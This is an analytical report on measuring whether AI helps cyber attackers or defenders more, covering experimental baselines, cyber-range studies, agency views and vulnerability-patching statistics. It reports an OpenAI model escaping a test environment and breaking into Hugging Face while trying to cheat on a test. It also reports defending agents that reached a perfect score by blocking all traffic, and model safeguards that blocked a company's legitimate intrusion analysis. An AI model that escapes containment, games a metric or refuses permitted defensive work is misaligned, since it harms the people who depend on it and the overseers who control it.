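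The defender may also be hard to identify. Lohn notes that the target of an attack and its defender are often different organisations, as when one company supplies the target's antivirus software and another protects it from denial-of-service attacks. A researcher who gives AI to the hospital's four IT staff, but not to the firm that monitors its network, may be testing the wrong people.

This rule is still the best guide to whom to study, but it doesn't cover what to measure, so studies also need a shared outcome for attackers and defenders.

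### One outcome for both sides

If a criminal group steals a firm's data, the attacker has won and the defender has lost, so one number measures both sides' results and there is no need to convert minutes into percentage points. The natural choice of experiment is a two-by-two design with four conditions: neither side has AI, only the attacker has it, only the defender has it, or both have it.

Take an invented criminal group that attacks a small firm and a bank. The figures are the share of its attacks that succeed.

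| Target (invented) | Neither has AI | Attacker only | Defender only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 30% | 50% | 20% | 45% |
| Bank | 5% | 10% | 1% | 3% |

The net change is the criminals' success rate when both sides have AI minus their success rate when neither does. For the same criminals using the same AI, it is +15 points against the firm and −2 points against the bank.

One-sided studies could not have predicted this. At the firm, AI adds 20 points when only the attacker has it and removes 10 when only the defender has it. Adding these effects would suggest a net change of +10, but the actual change is +15. At the bank, the one-sided effects are +5 and −4. Their sum of +1 would suggest that the bank ends up slightly worse off, but it ends up safer.

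Multiplying the ratios doesn't predict the combined effect either. At the firm, the attacker's AI multiplies the success rate by 1.67 and the defender's AI multiplies it by 0.67. Applying both ratios would give a success rate of 33%, far below the actual 45%. At the bank, the same method would give 2% rather than the actual 3%.

The sums fail because each side's AI changes how much the other's helps. The firm's AI lowers unaided criminals' success by 10 points, but lowers the success of criminals with AI by only 5. Perhaps it catches clumsy attacks and misses better ones, or raises alarms at night when nobody is there to respond. The bank's AI lowers success by 4 points for unaided criminals and 7 for criminals with AI, perhaps because AI-driven attacks are easier to notice and the bank has staff who act on what its AI detects.

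The one-sided conditions are still worth testing because many organisations will spend time in them. A firm that never adopts AI faces the 50% rate, so its change is +20 rather than +15. If a developer gives banks a new model some months before criminals can get it, the banks face the 1% rate during those months and the 3% rate afterwards. The column that applies at any given time therefore depends on who has access, which is the question Lohn raises.

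To have an 80% chance of detecting the firm's 15-point change, researchers would need about 160 attacks with neither side using AI and another 160 with both using it. Detecting the bank's 2-point change would take about 1,500 attacks in each condition. Agents can repeat an attack 1,500 times, but the condition without AI needs people. If each attack took one person two days, as in IARPA's experiment with red teams, that condition alone would take one attacker about 12 years of full-time work. Researchers could need far fewer attacks if they measured how far each one gets rather than only whether it succeeds.

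The attacker and defender baselines also have to use the same outcome. Lohn lists several meanings of the offence-defence balance, including how much each side spends, how much damage attacks do, how easily one state can coerce another, and how much inconvenience security causes. A count of successful attacks leaves out most of these. For example, a bank could reduce successful attacks to zero by switching off its computers, but the count would not include the losses from downtime. Expected loss is a better outcome in principle, since it can include the cost of downtime and of the defence itself, but nobody can observe it directly in a test.

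### From one pair to a total

To say anything about a whole country or economy, an analyst can extend the earlier formula for added harm to every important pair of attacker and defender, using the net change for each pair. The number of attacks and the damage per success act as weights. If attack numbers stay the same, the total is

change in losses = sum over all pairs of (attacks × net change in success rate × damage per success)

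The next table adds novices and a state to the invented example.

| Pair (invented) | Attacks a year | Success, neither → both | Damage per success | Change in successes | Change in losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, small firms | 10,000 | 2% → 8% | $20,000 | +600 | +$12m |
| Novices, banks | 1,000 | 0% → 0% | – | 0 | 0 |
| Criminals, small firms | 1,000 | 30% → 45% | $200,000 | +150 | +$30m |
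| Criminals, banks | 200 | 5% → 3% | $10m | −4 | −$40m |
| State, small firms | 10 | 80% → 90% | $1m | +1 | +$1m |
| State, banks | 10 | 40% → 30% | $40m | −1 | −$40m |
| Total | | | | +746 | −$37m |

Successful attacks rise by 746, yet total losses fall by $37 million. From the same facts, an analyst who counts break-ins would say that AI favours attackers, while one who counts losses would say that it favours defenders.

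The total also doesn't show who gains. Banks lose $80 million less, but small firms lose $43 million more, so "AI favours defenders" would be true of this economy as a whole but not of any small firm in it.

The weights can matter more than the success rates. Suppose AI also lets criminals attack small firms twice as often. Losses from that pair then rise by $120 million instead of $30 million, and the total moves from −$37 million to +$53 million, although no success rate has changed. A two-by-two trial can't measure these weights because the researchers decide how many attacks take place, so they have to come from incident data and estimates of how attackers will respond to lower costs.

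Nobody is likely to fill in the full table, since Lohn's 30 pairs with four conditions each would make 120 cells. It would be more sensible to start with the few pairs that probably matter most, such as criminals against small organisations and states against critical infrastructure.

### Tests that equip both sides

Most cyber tests have only an attacker, including AISI's comparison of open and closed models on simulated networks. Sperisen and colleagues want tests to include active defenders, arguing that attacker-only tests leave out AI's "counterbalancing" help to defenders. They admit that tests with defenders are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on how skilled the defenders are. Such tests therefore need a reference defender as well as a reference attacker.

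No published 2026 trial seems to cover all four conditions with people on both sides. The closest study, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026), used only AI agents. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked simulated networks, first with no defenders and then with AI agents defending them. Many of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, and others for CYBER RANGES, which provides simulated networks for military and government training.

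| Simulated network | Nobody defending | Claude Opus 4.6 defending the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | Attacker captured 6 of 6 targets | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines compromised | None |
| Technology company | Attacker took over the network | 45% fewer machines compromised, at a third of the speed |

The defender's effect depended heavily on how many machines it covered. On the 30-machine network, an agent that protected only one machine left the attacker with 18 to 21 targets, about as many as with no defender at all. An agent that controlled every machine stopped the attack completely and cost $1.31 to run.

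The defending agents got a perfect score on the 30-machine network by blocking all traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. A real company's customers and staff would presumably have been locked out along with the attacker. The 2026 experiment didn't penalise this because it scored only what the attacker captured. Balassone and colleagues did penalise it in their matches, and defence looked much weaker as a result.

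The comparison also exaggerates what AI adds to defence, because the alternative was no defender. The difference therefore combines the value of AI with the value of having any defender. Several of the machines had the default password "ubuntu", which a competent administrator might have changed within minutes. In a proper "attacker only" condition, people would defend with ordinary tools. The experiment also had no condition in which the attacker lacked AI, so it can't measure a net change.

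It does usefully warn that whether two models count as equally skilled can depend on the side they are on and the network they are defending. A smaller model, alias2-mini, which an organisation can run on its own hardware, captured no targets when attacking the 6- and 30-machine networks but defended them exactly as well as Opus. When defending the technology company's network, however, it locked itself out and failed to change stolen passwords, and the attacker compromised 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defence.

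Two other recent experiments each include part of the design. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), which shares its main title with the paper by Balassone and colleagues but is a different paper, gives strategic guidance to the attacking agent, the defending agent, both or neither. This is the right structure, but every agent has AI in all four conditions, so the experiment measures the value of the guidance rather than the value of AI. In *RvB* (2026), an AI attacker and an AI defender take turns on the same system. After each successful break-in, the attacker reports how to repeat it, and the defender uses the report to write a fix. This may be a good way to harden software, but defenders don't get such reports from real criminals.

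*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) comes closer to comparing different defenders fairly, because it tested trained software agents and five people with experience of reading system logs against the same automated attacker on the same network. However, five people are far too few to estimate anything precisely. They may also have done worse than they would at work, because they could use only one monitoring screen and a short menu of actions.

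Military exercises already bring skilled attackers and defenders together, and some now include AI. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes one in Estonia in November. Slayton doubts that such exercises produce uplift data as a by-product. In 2015, Slayton asked an organiser of the US National Security Agency's annual defence exercise how many attempts a successful break-in took. The organiser replied that nobody recorded this, because recording it would distract the attackers, and that the exercise was an artificial situation for teaching.

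AI weakens the objection about recording, because software can log every command an agent runs. The objection about realism still stands. Even so, an exercise could estimate net change for its own participants if the organisers were willing to choose at random which teams had AI in each round and which went without.

### What a study should report

Even studies that measure only attackers or only defenders would be easier to combine if researchers specified what they compared AI against. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested that researchers name the tool or workflow that AI replaces in each study, and proposed standard bundles of controls and baselines for common settings. In cybersecurity, an attacker's bundle might contain free exploit software and rented malware, and a defender's might contain an email filter and a commercial monitoring system. If studies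 used the same bundles, differences in their results would be easier to attribute to AI.

Researchers also need to account for participants' experience with AI. One interviewee thought that a newcomer to AI would show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use AI. Comparing students who use chatbots every day with security staff who have just received a new tool would partly measure familiarity. Researchers can give both sides the same training, or sort people by experience before assigning them to groups.

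The model can change too. An interviewee who was preparing a cybersecurity study noticed that the same model had begun refusing more requests, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version. If that happens between the attackers' trial and the defenders' trial, the two sides have in effect used different AI. Using the same fixed version in both trials would solve this, but it requires the developer's cooperation.

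STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, asks developers who compare an AI with people to describe the human sample and how they recruited it, report its scores, explain how its test differed from the AI's, and say how they got people to perform at their best. Describing the sample only as "novices" would not be enough, since that could mean schoolchildren or biology graduates. If there is no human comparison, the company has to explain why and offer another one. The first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. Because STREAM sets standards only for reporting, a badly chosen comparison could still pass if the company described it fully.

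For a two-sided cyber study, the description might look like this.

| Item | Too vague | Specific enough to compare (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Novices | Computing students with no security training, after four hours of practice with AI |
| Defender | A security team | Two analysts on weekday shifts at a firm of 200 people |
| Tools without AI | Standard tools | Named exploit software for attackers and a named monitoring system for defenders, both as of December 2025 |
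| AI | Leading models | One named version for both sides, with safeguards on |
| Time | Sufficient time | Five working days |
| Outcome | Performance | Customer records stolen, and hours for which the firm's services were down |

Giving both sides the same model makes the comparison cleanest, but it may not be the most realistic choice. Criminals might rely on an open-weight model that is some months old, while the firm's supplier uses the newest closed one. A researcher studying that contest should give each side the model it would have in practice, and state both versions and their dates. If some details, such as which flaws the attackers exploited, may be too dangerous to publish, STREAM recommends giving them to an independent body, such as a government security institute, and publishing a statement from it.

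## How has the choice of baseline changed the answer to who gains first?

Most published claims about whether AI helps attackers or defenders first don't specify the two sides and their tools this fully. Much of the disagreement shrinks once you identify which attacker and defender each author had in mind. Some remains because people also mean different things by "first".

### Two views from one agency

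In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders can't put AI to work as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out the reasoning. An attacker's exploit either works or it doesn't, and automated tools do well with such a clear signal, which defensive work often lacks. Defenders also act on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

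Three months earlier, Chismon's colleague Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, had sounded much more hopeful. According to *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026), he told a London conference that the British government was using AI to find flaws before its adversaries did, including some that would once have taken weeks or months to find.

The two officials were discussing different jobs. Chichester's defenders are testers who attack their own side's systems, so they get the same clear signal as a real attacker. Chichester compares the time they need with AI to the time they would have needed without it. Chismon's defenders run live networks, and Chismon compares them with attackers who have similar agents. Both officials can be right. Chichester also said that organisations can't patch everything.

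Chismon's argument is weaker for other actors. A software maker can test a fix on a copy of its product before anyone depends on it. The tests show fairly clearly whether the fix works, although some fixes pass and still leave the flaw open. A spy who must stay hidden for a year has problems more like a defender's, because access that works today doesn't prove that nobody has noticed, and one clumsy action can end the operation.

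The argument fits best when criminals attack an organisation that runs its own live systems, and recent events support it in that case. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week in November, which suggested that the rush to patch was breaking things. The NCSC apparently expects to solve this problem eventually, because it is building Cyber Shield, a system of agents meant to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon says nobody yet knows how to make such agents safe enough to act alone.

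### Does an attacker need to succeed only once?

The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term and perhaps defenders later. Attackers can compress tasks such as finding flaws and writing exploits into fewer steps, while defenders have to coordinate several teams and systems. The consultation also relies on the old maxim that defenders must protect everything all the time, while attackers need to succeed only once.

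The maxim that an attacker only has to succeed once is true of getting in. Suppose a company has 100 possible entry points and each has an independent 1% chance of being open to a particular attacker. The chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But once inside, the attacker has to avoid detection at every step. If the attack takes ten more steps and the company has a 20% chance of catching each one, the attacker gets through all ten only about 11% of the time. The chance of getting in and finishing unnoticed is about 7%.

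A company with nobody watching its network has no such second chance, so its risk stays at 63%. The near-term conclusion therefore seems much more reliable for a town council than for a bank with a good security team. It could still be right about the bank if AI makes attackers faster or quieter than the team can handle.

The long-term answer also depends on the defender. The Academies hope that defenders will gain a lasting advantage by using AI to check and repair their systems continuously, because they can see their own infrastructure better than an outsider can. Equifax, however, could not see all of its own infrastructure in 2017. The consultation gives no date for the change, but describes the transition as a challenge for the next several years.

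### The cost of running AI, and the value of delay

*Tipping the Scales*, a September 2025 report from the American defence think tank CNAS, judged that AI had so far helped defenders on balance. This does not necessarily contradict the Academies, because CNAS was counting older tools, which took little computation to run and let defenders work at scale. CNAS worried that newer models would be expensive. A defender might be unable to afford them across its whole network, while a well-funded attacker could still afford to aim them at one part.

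Suppose a thorough AI attack on one network costs $200, a little more than the median GPT-6.2 Astra run in AISI's test. A company with 500 such networks would pay $100,000 to test them all, while an attacker would pay $200 to try one. The company pays 500 times as much as the attacker whatever the price per run, but the price affects which companies and attackers can afford it. At $200, a large company can pay for regular tests and an amateur can afford an attack. At $100,000 a run, the company's bill would be $50 million, which hardly any company would pay, but a state could easily afford a few attacks.

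CNAS's argument applies to attackers who are rich and selective, and to defenders who have to cover everything themselves. It still partly holds at the low prices of late 2026, because AISI found that more computing kept producing more progress on its earlier ranges. It doesn't hold when the defender is a software maker, which can test a product once on behalf of 10,000 customers.

CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, says defenders could gain more from AI than attackers by imposing delays and friction, provided that AI reliably does the tasks that now overwhelm defenders and that defenders keep up with the faster discovery of flaws.

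Delay helps because AI can speed up the attacker's work but not a wait that the defender enforces. If an attack takes *w* hours of work, AI makes that work *s* times as fast, and the defender imposes *d* hours of waiting, then

attack time = *w*/*s* + *d*

Without an enforced wait, a tenfold speed-up cuts an attack that takes six hours of work to 36 minutes. If new administrator accounts can't do anything for five hours, the same speed-up only cuts the attack from 11 hours to 5.6. A security team that responds in 5.4 hours would have just enough time to stop it. At a firm that nobody watches over the weekend, the wait would only delay the theft. CSET's conclusion therefore depends on the kind of defender as well as on the quality of the AI.

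### A short window for attackers

In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* (August 2026), Lennart Maschmeyer of the Georgia Institute of Technology predicts that attackers will have a short period of opportunity because many organisations adopt AI late, but that defenders will have the long-term advantage. He argues that AI suits defence, which mainly needs fast and accurate detection, but not ambitious attacks, which need creativity and deception.

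Maschmeyer's example is an OpenAI model that escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It performed 17,600 actions within four days, and Hugging Face's own AI agents detected it quickly because it was so noisy. This is good evidence that a fast attack can be easy to spot. But the model had already got into a large corporate network, and it was trying to cheat on a test, not to spy, so it might have been quieter if somebody had told it to hide.

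The claim about creativity is also somewhat out of date, since the Astra models showed some creativity in AISI's Zero Energy test, although that test does not show whether they could have stayed hidden. Attackers may not need much creativity against weaker organisations. Martin reports that AI models from four companies reached real systems during security tests last summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

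Unlike most of the other assessments, Maschmeyer's distinguishes between types of actor. Maschmeyer concludes that state operations change least, the largest organisations gain most from AI defence, and small and medium-sized firms are the most attractive targets. The forecast of a long-term advantage for defenders applies mainly to large and capable organisations, and it could come true while attackers keep their advantage over trailing-edge organisations for years.

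The entries below are partly inferences, since several of the authors don't specify a baseline.

| Verdict | Attacker | Defender | AI compared with | Period | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chismon, NCSC | Anyone with agents and little fear of failure | Organisation running live systems | Traditional security work | Until agents can safely act alone | Attackers |
| Chichester, NCSC | Government's adversaries | Government testers | Testers without AI | Mid-2026 | Defenders |
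| CNAS | Well-funded and selective | Organisation covering its whole network | Cheap older tools | After 2025 | Possibly attackers |
| CSET | Many kinds | One that can impose delay | Several levels of AI | Conditional | Possibly defenders |
| National Academies | Anyone who needs one way in | Organisation protecting everything | Mostly human work | Near term, then longer term | Attackers, then perhaps defenders |
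| Maschmeyer | States and others | Late adopters, then large organisations | Human operators | Short term, then long term | Attackers, then defenders |

A conclusion about who gains first can become outdated even if the actors stay the same. RAND's conclusion about novices changed between May and June 2026, when RAND switched from studying 2025 chatbots to studying agents.

### Three meanings of "first"

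An actor can be first to *have* a capability, first to *use* it, or first to *change outcomes* (how often attacks succeed and how much damage they do). Chichester and Chismon were mostly talking about use. The Academies' warning of a period of elevated risk is about outcomes. AI companies that release a model to selected defenders before the public are trying to make defenders the first to have it, hoping that defenders will then also be first to use it and change outcomes.

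The side that has a capability first doesn't always change the outcome first. In early 2026 an autonomous research agent from the company Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in software made by BeyondTrust. The Record reports that Google saw one group exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. The researchers had the capability first and used it first, but for any customer that took longer than those few days to install the fix, the attackers may still have been the first to change the outcome. It isn't clear that the six groups used AI, and they didn't need to find the flaw because it had already been disclosed.

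The researchers may still have been right to disclose the flaw, since someone else might have found and exploited it before a fix existed.

### Who gets a head start from a restricted release?

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release, so that they could look for flaws in their own software. These partners were clearly ahead of the public on access. Whether their customers were ahead too depends on a simple condition:

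time to find + time to fix + time to install < head start

If open-weight models took 4 to 7 months to catch up with Mythos Preview, as AISI's comparison suggests, the partners' head start ended between August and November.

A partner that found a flaw in its own product in the first month, fixed it in two weeks and updated its customers automatically would have finished with months to spare. Fixing a flaw in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, could take longer. Suppose the report takes three months to reach the volunteers, they need two months to fix the flaw, and a factory that uses the software takes another 45 days to install the fix. The whole process would take about six and a half months, which is longer than a four-month head start and only about two weeks shorter than a seven-month head start.

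Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. This is probably too optimistic for planning, because maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them by then, and the average presumably leaves out those still unpatched.

Restricted release can also exclude defenders who urgently need the AI. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with Claude models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the company used Chinese open-weight models instead. Hugging Face is not a trailing-edge organisation, but for this analysis it was at a disadvantage compared with an approved defender who faced fewer restrictions.

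Both big American programmes have since widened. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced in August that security vendors would build the company's models into products that defenders already use. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic merged its defender programmes into three tiers of access in October. Access through vendors seems more promising for small firms.

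### How many flaws did the programmes fix?

In the first weeks of Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

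Progress was much slower in open-source software. Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find there. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source flaws found by Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
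| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, the number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and the number of patched flaws by about 3. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, yet the backlog tripled. Someone could fairly call this progress based on the share or failure based on the backlog.

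Not every report in the backlog describes a dangerous flaw. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, at some maintainers' request, and some will be false alarms. Claude also tends to rate flaws as more serious than maintainers do. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

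The number of fixes is also disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from 421 to 629. Garrity, who wrote both VulnCheck posts, had already failed to reconcile the two sets of figures in September. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the models, so neither is neutral. Even by Anthropic's figures, fewer than 2% of the candidates have led to a known patch.

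Neither count includes what partners fixed in their own products, so 629 is not the total for Glasswing. The difference between partners and volunteers is probably the most useful finding. Anthropic says that customers of Claude Security, a tool for scanning a company's own code, used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched in months of reports, many of them from the stronger Mythos Preview. The flaws may have been easier to fix, but Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code without having to wait for volunteers. Having engineers who can change the code seems to have mattered more than having the best model.

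OpenAI's figures are larger. Codex Security, a tool in its defender programme, Daybreak, had scanned more than 30,000 codebases by June, and OpenAI says human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed. That is a little over two per codebase, but the total can't fairly be compared with Anthropic's 629 because it doesn't show how many findings were serious. In August OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for approved defenders. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI's engineers had used the model to find two high-severity flaws in Chrome, which Google then patched, and OpenAI also found three critical flaws in a popular database.

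In these totals, a flaw counts as patched once the software maker has released a fix. Anthropic points out that releasing a fix doesn't guarantee that many users have installed it. The programmes therefore provide good evidence about access and use, but much less about outcomes.

### Record patching, but how many more attacks?

Martin reported on 22 September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. On its face, this is good news for defenders, who seem to have been first to use AI on a large scale.

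Eight days later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) made the picture less comfortable. According to The Record, the number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is about 17.6 a month against 10.6, a rise of two thirds. (Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives Google's figure as almost 100%, presumably from a different comparison.)

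Google's figures don't refute Martin's, because the number of exploited flaws isn't the number of attacks. They also support opposite conclusions, since the number of exploited flaws rose while the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited seems to have fallen slightly, from a little over 0.25% in 2025 to somewhat more than 0.2% in 2026. These shares are rough because the totals come from different counts. An analyst who cares about break-ins should give more weight to the number, because disclosing a flaw that nobody would have exploited lowers the share without making anyone safer.

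Google attributes the rise to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws, not to a surge in new zero-days. It thinks attackers may find it easier to use AI to study patches and announcements than to discover flaws from scratch. If so, the record number of patches gives them more material.

Later figures don't settle the question. Hendrix and Faler report that the year's disclosures passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the 2025 total, and British officials said that month that they still hadn't seen a matching rise in exploitation. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be from about 0.05% to 1.6%, so the result doesn't show that flaws found by AI are less useful to attackers than other flaws. Some of the 442 were also published only recently, and attackers may still exploit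 them.

Experts who seem to disagree about the trend may be watching different defenders. In early November Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system, saw signs that the surge in patches prompted by AI had peaked. Days later Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, reportedly warned that a tsunami of vulnerabilities was months away and that there wouldn't be time to patch critical infrastructure. Torvalds sees patches as they enter one very well-staffed project. A power company has to install patches from all its suppliers, and some suppliers will take months to produce them, so its peak could come much later.

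Totals also don't show who is attacking. Google's count includes the BeyondTrust flaw once, although at least six groups exploited it, and the count would be the same whether they had broken into ten organisations or ten thousand. A criminal who uses AI to attack twice as many firms through the same old flaw adds nothing to the count, and neither does one who logs in with a stolen password. A spy who stays hidden for a year won't appear in this year's attack figures.

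Small organisations are probably the easiest to miss. Suppose AI reduces break-ins at large companies from 400 to 200 a year and raises them at small firms from 600 to 800. The true total stays at 1,000. If large companies report every break-in and small firms report only half, the reported total falls from 700 to 600. Officials would see an improvement even though break-ins at small firms rose by a third.
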